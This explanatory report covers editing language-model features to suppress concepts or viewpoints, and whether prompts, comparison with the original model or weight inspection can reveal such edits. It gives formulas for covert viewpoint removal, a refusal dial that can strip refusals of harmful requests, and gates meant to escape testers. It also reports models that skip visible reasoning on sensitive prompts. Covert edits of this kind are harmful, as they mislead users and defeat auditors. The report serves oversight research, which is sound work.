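# Removing concepts from language models by editing internal features: whether prompts can reveal it, and what that means for oversight

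## What a feature edit is and what an outside observer can see

A language model produces text by computing long lists of numbers, and researchers can find patterns in those numbers that correspond to particular subjects or opinions. A feature edit suppresses or strengthens such patterns, which changes what the model writes but not the text it receives. In a hypothetical example, a public library offers its readers a chatbot that explains tax forms and homework problems well. When readers ask about raising the minimum wage, it describes what low-paid workers would gain, accurately and with figures, but never mentions that some employers might cut jobs. Readers who ask the question in ten different ways get competent answers that all omit this point. The library publishes the chatbot's standing instructions, which don't mention wages.

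The techniques for building something like this exist. In May 2024 the AI developer Anthropic strengthened the internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in its Claude 3 Sonnet model and put the result online for 24 hours. Most answers drifted towards the bridge, whatever the question. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, explained that the company had neither added an instruction to the input nor retrained the model. A later experiment is closer to the library example. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, shifted the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model whose weights Meta publishes, along a line that separates Republican from Democratic text. Given the opening words "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", the model cited the Economic Policy Institute on gains for about 41 million workers when shifted leftward, and the Cato Institute on a cost of about $1,200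 a year to the average family when shifted rightward.

### From text to activations

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, one part brings in information from earlier tokens, another part processes the result, and both add what they compute to the list. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, and the software uses them to draw the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

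Concepts become clearly readable partway through a model's layers. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the model and trained a probe at every layer, a simple classifier that predicts the author's party from the activation. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one, so 0.5 is guessing. The lowest five layers scored between 0.53 and 0.70. The score had passed 0.92 by layer 14 and was about 0.945 at the last layer. Tam chose layer 18 for the edit because the party signal was already stable there and enough layers remained for the change to affect the wording.

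### Features and sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers learn little from examining the 4,096 numbers one at a time and look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed proportion in which many of the numbers rise and fall together, and a feature is a direction that tends to be active when a recognisable concept is present. The linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent concepts as directions, supports this search. So does the superposition hypothesis, that a network can hold more features than it has numbers by using directions almost at right angles to one another.

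The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the model's activation, b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction vector, and each f is that feature's activation, a number giving its strength in this piece of text. The SAE computes each f by multiplying x by learned weights, adding a constant and setting any negative result to zero. Training penalises both the gap between x and the sum and the total size of the f values. The second penalty pushes most f values to zero, so only a few of the SAE's very many features are active on any given token.

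*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method works on a commercial model. The researchers trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and their sum captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers clamped the feature, holding it at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. The clamping result matters more for editing because it shows that the feature influences what the model writes, whereas activity on relevant text alone would show only a correlation.

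Suppression removes selected terms from the same sum. In the library's case, the activation for a sentence about wages might break down into terms for wage policy, workers' gains, job losses and a formal tone, and an editor would remove only the job-loss term. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes an intervention that subtracts only the selected features' contributions and keeps the rest of the original activation, including whatever the SAE failed to capture. When the serving software does this as the model generates text, it is a run-time edit and leaves the stored parameters unchanged. A weight edit writes the change into the parameters permanently.

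SAEs are imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the copies that a 16-million-feature SAE produced, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The paper adds that an SAE often has no small set of features for the concept someone wants, and that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) still describes the efficacy of SAEs as debated. An editor can therefore easily miss part of a concept or disturb a neighbouring one. Both errors can leave measurable differences in answers, activations or weights that an observer might find.

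### Where suppression can be built in

A feature edit is one of several ways to keep a subject out of a model's answers. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) lists the established ones: filtering the training corpus, fine-tuning, training on human preferences, system instructions, and a second model that checks questions and answers. These methods differ in what they leave behind for someone to read.

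| Where | What the developer or operator does | What remains to read |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaves documents out before training | Nothing in the conversation; the corpus and the filtering rules, if the developer discloses them |
| Later fine-tuning | Trains the model towards refusals or preferred answers | Often a stock refusal phrase; the training examples; the weights before and after |
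| System prompt | Adds standing instructions to every conversation | The instruction itself, for anyone who can see the whole input |
| Output filter | Runs a separate program that blocks or replaces answers | Often a visibly blocked answer; the filter's code and logs |
| Feature edit | Changes chosen features at run time or in the weights | Nothing in the input; code in the serving software, or altered weights |

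The rows differ less for an ordinary user than the table suggests. Operators often hide the system prompt, and a user who cannot see it has no more to read than a user facing a feature edit. The model's answers may not show which method was used either. In preliminary tests for Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), written instructions and feature edits shifted a model's political answers with similar strength and similar side effects. An auditor with the full input can find and quote a system prompt, but cannot find a feature edit there because it adds no text to the input.

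Knowing the mechanism also doesn't establish its purpose. Cyberey and Evans point out that safety training and censorship are both meant to stop outputs that the model's trainer does not want, and that which name observers use depends on their values. In the models derived from DeepSeek-R1 that they examined, the suppression came from training.

### Three strengths of removal

People can mean very different things when they claim to have "removed" a concept from a model. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept, for its purposes, as a group of words, examples or features that people recognise as sharing a property and that researchers can locate inside the model. Its examples include Harry Potter and guns.

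The weakest claim about an edit is that the model no longer mentions the concept in answer to ordinary questions. A stronger claim is that nobody can get the model to mention it by rephrasing, switching languages, using a jailbreak (a prompt crafted to defeat restrictions) or briefly training the model further. The evidence for this claim is limited to the methods that have been tried. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, cite several studies in which paraphrased or multilingual questions were enough to recover content that a model had supposedly forgotten. The strongest claim is that the model no longer represents the concept, so nobody could recover it from the activations or the weights.

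Research on unlearning, the attempt to make a model lose chosen knowledge, uses similar scales. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal, which targets the influence of training data on the parameters, from suppression, which targets the outputs. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish behavioural suppression, weakened representation and true forgetting, and they found no family of methods that achieves true forgetting, which requires a model equivalent to one trained without the data. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for an exact or approximate version of that standard. The standard concerns data, however, and a concept can remain after any particular set of documents is deleted. A model retrained without them may still answer partly correctly from what it learned elsewhere.

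*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) shows how, at the last step of the computation, a model can represent information that never reaches its output. Let R be the final activation and W the matrix of weights that turns it into token scores, so that the scores are WR + b. If Wv is the same number for every token, for some direction v, then moving R along v shifts all the scores equally. The softmax cancels equal shifts, so the output does not change. Information stored along v is therefore fully present in the activation but never affects the text. The paper's theorem extends this to directions that W treats almost equally across tokens. If the inequality along v is at most ε, the information that leaks into the output is at most ε² times the variance of the signal stored there. The lower bound on the information in the activation does not depend on ε.

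The theorem establishes that the gap can exist, but whether it exists in a given model has to be measured. In one example, a Llama 2 model gave the year of a celebrity's party as 2004 after unlearning, while a probe that generated text from layer 28 gave 2005, the correct year.

### Topics and viewpoints

Anyone with access to a chatbot can check whether a whole topic has been removed by asking questions whose answers they already know. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this with 50 open questions after erasing a concept. A removed viewpoint is harder to detect because the topic remains. The library's chatbot, for example, still discusses the minimum wage, and every sentence it writes may be true. There is no correct figure for how often an argument should come up, so a reader will notice the omission only if they already know the argument and look for it across many answers.

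Features exist at this finer grain. In *Evaluating feature steering*, Anthropic varied the strength of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology. Strengthening one for anti-abortion views raised the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and strengthening one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47%. Within a moderate range of strengths, scores on a general knowledge test held up, so a drop in overall quality would not have revealed the edits. The anti-abortion feature also changed answers on immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. Such edits don't require SAEs. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports shifting political leaning in several languages by changing attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, at run time.

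Removing a viewpoint does not make a model neutral, either. When Tam deleted the partisan component, some answers became flat and factual, but others kept a partisan lean. The completion of "Medicare for All would", for example, still described the policy as a step back for patient care. Tam offers several explanations, including that partisanship occupies more than one direction and that later layers rebuild the signal. This makes it harder for an outside observer to infer an editor's intention from a one-sided answer. An editor may have removed the other side, or tried and failed to balance the model, or the training data may have lacked that side.

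### Two meanings of "detecting it from prompts"

Using prompts to reveal a feature edit could mean either of two procedures. One is to read the model's input, which includes the user's question, the system prompt and any other text the model receives. This cannot reveal a feature edit, because the edit is not in the text. Even if the library published its instructions completely and honestly, they would not show the edit.

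The other procedure is to send test prompts and study the answers, which sometimes works. A single exchange was enough to show that something was odd about Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Whether testing reveals a subtler edit depends on the questions asked. Tam tried the partisan shift on prompts with no explicit political content. Depending on the direction of the shift, the model appealed to different authorities and values when asked about the American Dream, and named different cities when asked where to move. Its answers about which car to buy and how to power a home showed no effect, so a tester who asked only those questions would have missed the edit. The edited model also attributed invented statements to real public figures. An alert reader could check these, but unedited models invent quotations too.

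A successful test of this kind shows a pattern in the answers, but it does not show which row of the table explains it.

### Three levels of access

What an observer can detect depends on their access to the model. An observer with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers, and must rely on something other than the model to judge whether those answers are complete. Nearly all users and many auditors have only this kind of access.

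An observer who also has the original model, from before the edit, can put the same questions to both versions. The observer then relies much less on general expectations about the debate, because anything the original training left out is missing from both. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B in this way before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. Before that training, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with an attack on the policy, and afterwards it gave a neutral description. The neutral answer, read alone, gives no sign that the model once produced a partisan one. Shankar and colleagues define their intermediate level differently, as knowledge of the model's architecture or of the unlearning method applied to it. That knowledge helps an attacker but doesn't provide an original model to compare with the edited one.

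White-box access, the ability to inspect a model's weights and activations, can reveal things that questions do not bring out. When Tam asked Llama directly to name the party behind each tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time. The probe on its activations separated the parties with a score of 0.945. The two figures measure different things, and many of the tweets carry no party signal, but Tam takes the gap to mean that the model holds much more partisan information than its answers show. Developing the method took more than 1,000 hours of GPU time, even on a model that is small by current standards. Outsiders cannot inspect ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini this way because their developers do not publish the weights.

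A run-time edit leaves the weights unchanged, so an inspector whose white-box access covers only the weight file is examining the original model. To find the edit, the inspector also needs the serving software, or activations recorded while the system is answering.

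## Suppressing a feature while the model runs

A run-time edit needs only a few lines of code in the software that serves the model. The code changes some of the numbers in the activations at a chosen layer, and the remaining layers process the altered activations as they would any others.

### From examples to an altered answer

An editor needs a direction for the concept. The usual method starts with two sets of texts that differ in that concept, such as statements for and against taxing wealth. The editor runs both sets through the model, records the activations and looks for a direction that separates them. This can be the difference between the two sets' average activations, or the weights of a trained probe. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) used probes, one for each ideological axis at each chosen layer, on 7-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek and Mistral. The choice can matter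 a lot. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, Tam found that the difference of averages separated Republican from Democratic tweets with a score of 0.715, while the probe scored 0.945. An editor who has a sparse autoencoder with labelled features can search the labels for the concept instead of collecting example texts.

Editors then choose which layer to edit and how strongly. In *Steering Towards Fairness*, the middle layers carried the strongest ideological signal, while early layers captured vocabulary and very late ones mostly affected fluency. Hu, Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they edited Llama 3 8B in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. Changes at very early or very late layers either pushed the activations far outside their normal range or hardly moved them. Editors find the right strength by trial and error, since a push that is too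 weak has no effect and one that is too strong makes the sentences incoherent. Tam used pushes measuring 15% to 30% of the activation's length.

The software then applies the change at each token, and generation otherwise continues as usual. If the edit introduces a word early on, that word becomes part of the text the model continues from.

### The arithmetic of removal and clamping

Let h be an activation and v a direction of length one. The product h·v, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, measures how much of h lies along v. Removing the direction means subtracting exactly that much:

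h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the concept's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the software subtracts 2v = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product h′·v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing along v remains. The part of h at right angles to v is unchanged. The calculation is the same in Llama 3.1 8B, but with 4,096 numbers.

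Clamping, in the form that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses, changes one term in the sum that a sparse autoencoder produces. If the feature has activation f and direction d, and the editor wants the value c, the term fd becomes cd and every other term stays as it was:

h′ = h + (c − f)d

With f = 2 and d = (0.6, 0.8), clamping to c = 0 gives (0.8, −0.6) again. Clamping to c = −3 gives (2, 1) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1, −3), which points away from the concept.

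The two operations give the same result at zero here only because f equals h·v. A real autoencoder computes f with separate weights, so setting a feature to zero can leave some of the activation along its direction. Editors can also add a multiple of v to every activation, h′ = h + αv, whether or not the concept is present.

### A dial for refusal

Cyberey and Evans built an edit that controls how often a model refuses to answer. They began by giving each prompt x a refusal score. They sampled the first few tokens of possible replies and matched them against stock phrases, with f(s) = 1 for a reply s that refused, −1 for one that complied and 0 for an unclear one. The score weights these values by the probability of each reply:

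refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

The researchers used the scores to sort the prompts into a refusing group, a complying group and a grey zone between them. The average activation of the grey zone served as a neutral reference point. For each of the other two groups, they averaged the activations' differences from that point, giving more weight to prompts with stronger scores, and scaled the result to length one. Subtracting the compliance vector from the refusal vector gave the refusal–compliance vector. They computed one for each layer, using the activation of each prompt's last token, and then used a separate set of prompts to pick the vector that best separated refusal from compliance and best tracked the scores. They adapted this method from one for gender bias in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025).

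The edit itself combines removal with a push:

h′ = h − proj_v(h) + λv*

Here proj_v(h) is the part of the activation that lies along the vector, measured from the neutral point, and v* is the vector scaled to the length that corresponds to full refusal. Setting the coefficient λ to +1 sets every token to full refusal, −1 pushes towards compliance, and 0 removes the existing signal without adding anything.

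Cyberey and Evans tested eight open-weight chat models on 300 requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday harmless instructions. Unedited, the models refused with an average probability of 0.01 to 0.03. Setting λ = +1 raised this to between 0.93 and 1.00 in six of the models, but only to 0.69 in Yi-1.5-6B and 0.47 in Llama-2-7B. Setting λ = −1 cut the probability of refusing harmful requests to below 0.10 for most models. In Gemma-2B, it fell from 0.94 to 0.02 on one standard set of these requests.

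Removing the signal without adding anything back (λ = 0) did not switch refusal off. The models still refused with a probability of around 0.5. The direction carries both "refuse" and "comply", so an editor who wants a particular behaviour must also add a value along it.

A company could steer the same model differently for different customers. Cyberey and Evans imagine a vendor who steers towards refusal for under-age users and towards compliance for business clients. Two people could then send the same prompt to the same weights and get different answers.

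### "Thought suppression" in models derived from DeepSeek-R1

Cyberey and Evans also found a second kind of suppression, which came from training. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers, and its developer released smaller models trained on its outputs. Cyberey and Evans tested three of these smaller models on 1,455 prompts that other people had compiled as likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party, along with 513 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. On the politically sensitive prompts, the models often opened the reasoning section and immediately closed it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did this on 60% of those prompts, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models did it on about 75%. On harmful prompts, the rate never exceeded about 5%.

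When the models refused a sensitive prompt, they nearly always left the reasoning section empty. They also left it empty for many sensitive prompts they didn't refuse. The 7-billion-parameter model answered about 44% of sensitive prompts with neither reasoning nor a refusal phrase. A tester who counted only refusals would have missed these answers, which often followed the Chinese government's position.

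The researchers used this pattern to steer the model. Whether the model is about to reason depends on the token after the marker that opens the reasoning section, so they scored each prompt by the difference between two token probabilities and built a vector as before. A positive λ made the model skip its reasoning more often, and a negative λ restored it. With λ = −1, the 7-billion-parameter model listed reasons why the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown is a taboo subject, including government censorship. Its answer on Taiwan's independence moved from the official One-China position at the start to calling Taiwan an independent nation at λ = −1.5. Steering thus brought out content that the models already held but left out of their ordinary answers.

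### Why setting a feature to zero does little

Researchers first tried to suppress knowledge with sparse autoencoder features in 2024. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested two small models from Google's Gemma family on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options.

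One test used a question about antibiotic resistance in bats and a feature that was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. Clamping the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still chose the right answer, A, with a probability above 0.99. A clamp of −5 changed almost nothing. Between −10 and −15 the probability of A began to fall, and by about −20 the model chose C with a probability above 0.99. Scores on unrelated questions held steady with clamps down to −30.

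The model had therefore switched from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one, whereas a model without the knowledge should guess and be right in about 6 of the 24 orderings. The edit stopped the model from answering correctly in 19 of the 24 orderings here, and in 2 to 24 for other features and questions.

Removal was also weak in Cyberey and Evans's models at λ = 0 and in Tam's experiment, where some completions kept a partisan lean. Tam's suggestion that later layers may rebuild a deleted concept would also explain the bat question. Reliable suppression usually requires pushing past zero, which moves the activation further from anything the model normally computes.

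Clamping several features together removed more knowledge but did more damage. Farrell and colleagues compared clamping 10, 20 and 50 features with RMU, an established method that retrains some of the weights to scramble activations on the unwanted subject. At similar levels of forgetting, the feature edits reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but disturbed the prediction of ordinary web text less. They also tested whether the feature's own direction mattered by pushing activations along a random feature's direction whenever the chosen feature became active. This worked much less well than the real direction in one Gemma model but equally well in the other, where the edit may have worked simply by disrupting the model's processing whenever biology came up. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of intervening would have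 to improve a great deal.

### Edits that act only when the topic comes up

Much of this damage came from editing features while the model processed text unrelated to the target. A feature for natural selection can briefly activate on a history question, and a fixed rule then clamps it there too. Conditional methods test the text first and apply the edit only if it passes.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, gave the idea a simple form:

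h′ = h + g·αv

Here v is a direction for refusal, α is the strength, and g is a gate that is either 0 or 1. The software sets the gate by measuring how closely the activation aligns with a second direction, which represents a type of request, and comparing the result with a threshold. The researchers found this second direction by contrasting examples, which in their main test were 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and a set of ordinary ones. An automatic search then chose the layer and the threshold. An operator can build rules from such gates, for example "refuse anything that isn't about legal advice", and can join several conditions with "or".

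Applying the refusal direction without the gate made a small Qwen model decline to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, the model gave a poor answer that started with "The European Union", but it still refused to write a story that romanticised suicide. Once the gate opens during an answer, the edit stays on for every later step.

When the gate is shut (g = 0), the edited model computes exactly what the original does, because h′ = h + 0 = h. Each later layer receives the same numbers and applies the same weights, so the scores for the next token are also the same. If the gate stays shut at every token, the whole answer has the same probability as in the original model. The two models may still print different answers, but only because the software picks tokens at random, as it would in two runs of the original.

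For edits based on an autoencoder, this holds only if the software adds back ε, the part of the activation h that the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ misses. If no features are changed, the result is then ĥ + ε = h. Passing on ĥ alone would slightly change every answer, whatever the subject.

The library chatbot with the missing argument about job losses could work this way. If the gate opened only for questions about wage policy, the chatbot would give the same help with tax forms and homework as the original model. A tester who never asked about wage policy would in effect be testing an unedited model.

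#### Dynamic guardrails

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, applied a gate to clamping and called the method Dynamic SAE Guardrails. It first ranks features by how strongly they respond to texts on the unwanted subject compared with ordinary texts, measured by the average of their squared activations. It keeps 10 to 20 of the best. For each new input, the software calculates the share of tokens on which at least one of these features is active:

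ρ(x) = (tokens with a selected feature active) ÷ (all tokens)

If ρ(x) exceeds a threshold, the software clamps all the selected features to a large negative number at every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. The researchers usually set the threshold at the 95th percentile of ρ for ordinary texts, so about one in twenty of the ordinary texts used for calibration would trigger the edit. Higher thresholds suppressed less of the unwanted subject, and thresholds below the 90th percentile did more harm to general knowledge.

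On Gemma 2 2B, the method cut accuracy on the biological weapons questions to 29.64%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy after RMU was 50.00%. Comparing the method with ungated clamping is more informative because it isolates the effect of the gate. At high clamp strengths, both versions suppressed the subject, but the ungated version also lost accuracy on general questions, while the gated version kept more than 99% of it.

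An editor may not need example texts to choose which features to suppress. Muhamed and colleagues searched a public database of feature labels for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the 20 most relevant features for each. With a suitable threshold, suppressing these features still outperformed RMU and the 2024 clamping method. The researchers warn that people could use the same technique to censor information or suppress viewpoints.

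#### Other gates and what their scores mean

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, noticed that features are rarely at exactly zero, so a rule that acts on any positive value acts too often. When a biology feature passes a small threshold, their Refusal Clamp clamps a different feature, labeled as related to refusal. It suppressed more than RMU did but also reduced the model's general knowledge more. In a small test with adversarial text added to the prompt, the edited model produced gibberish, which any user would notice.

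Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, use features only to decide when to act. Their system, ARIA, tracks how often and how strongly each feature has been active in the conversation so far, and feeds these figures to a simple classifier. If the classifier's score reaches a threshold, the system replaces the response with "I don't know." Otherwise the original model continues unchanged. Because ARIA suppresses no feature, it is an output filter that reads activations. It added almost nothing to response time or memory use.

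The table shows these measurements before and after applying each method. The tests differ, so the results do not rank the methods. The first two rows start at 100% because they include only questions that the original model always answered correctly.

| Method | When it acts | Unwanted knowledge, before → after | General knowledge, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping without a gate (Farrell and colleagues, retested by Muhamed and colleagues) | On any token where a selected feature is active | 100% → 59.22% (biology) | 100% → 99.03% |
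| Dynamic SAE Guardrails (Muhamed and colleagues) | When enough of the text's tokens activate the features | 100% → 29.64% (biology) | 100% → 99.34% |
| Refusal Clamp (Khoriaty and colleagues) | When a selected feature passes a small threshold | 58.60% → 27.18% (biology) | 57.10% → 53.52% |
| ARIA on Gemma 3 1B (Li and colleagues) | When a classifier flags the conversation | 32.21% → 0.00% (cybersecurity) | 35.89% → 34.53% |

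ARIA's score of zero, which looks like the strongest result, shows that the system declined to answer. The questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed would get about 25%. The original model scored only 32%, which suggests that it had little of this knowledge to begin with.

Li and colleagues also prove limits on the effects of a gate's errors. If the gate misses a fraction ε_f of the text on the unwanted subject, the average leakage is at most ε_f times the worst possible leakage. If it opens on a fraction ε_r of other text, the average damage there is at most ε_r times the worst possible damage. The first bound assumes that the intervention works perfectly whenever it is applied, in which case all the edit's visible errors come from the gate.

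Some of those errors had nothing to do with the subject. When Li and colleagues traced false alarms back to individual features, they found one that responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is". That phrasing was common in the cybersecurity training examples, so the classifier had partly learned a writing style. An edit of this kind can therefore misfire on harmless questions.

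Newer gates control the edit more finely. According to *GAPS* (2026), some methods scale the edit with a probe's output instead of switching it on and off, and GAPS itself gates each number in the activation separately at each step. The edited model then matches the original only where the scale is exactly zero.

### Shifting a viewpoint

Researchers have mostly measured how well steering changes political views without using gates. Hu and colleagues split "left" and "right" into four dimensions (economic, diplomatic, civil and social) and found directions for each in eight open models. They then asked Mistral 7B whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. The unedited model's answer covered both sides, mentioning inequality as well as family legacies. Steering the model left produced an answer that challenged the legitimacy of inheritance. Steering it right at strength 1.5 produced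 support, with some remaining concern for other people's access to money. At strength 2, the answer was enthusiastic approval and left out the opposing side.

At strength 2.5, the answer became a string of repeated phrases about believing and agreeing. Hu and colleagues call the intervention "undetectable", but the examples show only that a single answer reads as an ordinary opinion at a well-chosen strength. At a slightly higher strength, anybody can see that something is wrong.

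In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, editing attention heads shifted the models' political positions consistently across paraphrased prompts, so rephrasing a question would not have undone the shift.

Tam's 150 prompts on contested issues show that steering can also fail to have the intended effect. For the prompt "Repealing Obamacare would", steering left and steering right both produced arguments against repeal, one citing a Democratic senator and the other citing medical associations. Invented quotations appeared even at the lowest steering strength Tam tried.

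Tam's autoencoder results give some reason to think an editor could remove one argument and leave the rest of a debate alone, as in the library example. Of the ten features that contributed most to the partisan direction, five were recognisable political themes, including one for voting rights and one for attacks on the administration over tax and immigration enforcement. Another responded to heated rhetoric from both parties. But Tam steered the whole partisan direction rather than the separate themes, so the experiment shows that narrower targets exist, but not that suppressing one would remove only that theme.

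In its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic steered individual features and found that their effects did not always match their labels. Strengthening a feature for left-wing ideologies cut the share of anti-immigration answers from 25% to nearly zero, as one would expect. Strengthening one for political neutrality raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split, but also raised anti-immigration answers by 24%. A feature for awareness of gender bias increased measured gender bias by 10%. Anthropic's explanation is that researchers label a feature by the texts on which it is active, which may not predict what strengthening it does.

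Strengthening the features for neutrality and multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test. The multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and overall bias by about 3%, with no loss of accuracy on that test. These figures come from multiple-choice questions with ten sampled answers each, so they provide little evidence about what the model would leave out of a longer explanation.

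### Effects on other subjects

An edit aimed at one concept often changes answers about another. Editing the gender-bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet also raised age bias by 13%, although texts about age did not necessarily activate that feature. Hu and colleagues' measurements suggest this can happen because the directions for different concepts are correlated. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for strong authority, a right-wing one, so an edit along one would also shift the other. At layer 28 the correlation was −0.17, so the spillover depends on which layer is edited.

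Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that strengthening refusal in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini made the model reject more safe requests and lowered its scores on factual and reasoning tests. The model never refused a question on those tests, so extra refusals cannot explain the drop. When Anthropic steered features in Claude 3 Sonnet, general knowledge held up for all of them at steering strengths from −5 to 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

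Two papers from 2026 measure these effects more broadly. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* records in a matrix how steering each of many behaviours strengthens or weakens 67 others in models from the Gemma and Qwen families. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* combines eleven kinds of side effect into one score for two Gemma 2 models. It finds that among methods with an adjustable strength, a stronger effect on the target generally brings more side effects. No method of editing activations did better than a plain written instruction across the whole trade-off between target effect and side effects. At low strengths, however, some edits slightly improved the model's performance on other measures, so a careful edit need not make the model look worse.

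Results from one model also transfer poorly to another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) notes that steering effects vary substantially across prompts, concepts and models, and that a change in behaviour need not come from the meaning of the chosen direction. Its tests therefore compare each edit with control directions, including ones of the same size built from shuffled labels. Most of the viewpoint results above come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Claude 3 Sonnet dates from early 2024. These results show that run-time edits can shift a model's stance, but they give little basis for predicting how large or clean the shift would be in a current commercial system.

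## Writing the edit into the weights

A run-time edit works only while the serving software applies it, so anyone who runs the model file with ordinary software gets the original model. An editor who wants lasting suppression can change the weights instead. The edited model needs no extra code and runs as fast as before, and everyone who downloads it gets the edit. If the library had taken its chatbot from a public repository, somebody else might already have edited out the argument about job losses. The library would then serve the edited model without knowing it, and would find nothing unusual in its instructions or serving code.

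Researchers who want to remove dangerous or private knowledge prefer permanent edits for the same reason. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) argue that run-time suppression is ineffective once a developer releases a model's weights, because the knowledge is still in the file. But a weight edit is less flexible. Every user of the file gets the same edit, so an operator who wants to treat customers differently has to keep several copies of the model.

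### Projection as a change to a matrix

The simplest weight edit stores the projection formula in the model's own matrices. Each part of a layer finishes by multiplying a list of numbers z by a matrix W and adding the result, h = Wz, to the activation. Removing a direction v of length one from that result gives:

h′ = h − v(vᵀh) = Wz − vvᵀWz = (I − vvᵀ)Wz

Here vᵀh is the dot product of v and h, vvᵀ is the square table of every entry of v multiplied by every other, and I is the matrix that leaves a list unchanged. Nothing in the bracket depends on the text, so the editor can do this multiplication once and store the result:

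W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

For the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the rows of I − vvᵀ are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). If the original layer's output was (2, 1), the edited layer produces (0.64 × 2 − 0.48 × 1, −0.48 × 2 + 0.36 × 1) = (0.8, −0.6), the same result as the run-time edit.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) notes that storing the edit in the weights adds no computation when the model runs. It also proves that if the activations average zero and vary equally in all directions, no other linear adjustment can remove their correlation with the concept while changing them less than this projection does. Activations that don't meet these conditions may change more than necessary. Subtracting twice as much reverses the concept instead of removing it, turning (2, 1) into (−0.4, −2.2). An editor can store this reversal just as easily, as (I − 2vvᵀ)W.

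Changing one matrix is rarely enough, because later layers can add the direction back. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, list three kinds of matrices that write to the activation: the token embedding table (which turns each token into a list of numbers), the output matrices of the attention parts, and the output matrices of the MLPs (which process each token's list separately). They also point out that these matrices can't store a constant push, h + αv. A matrix only transforms what it receives, so the push would need a separate added constant, which many current models lack.

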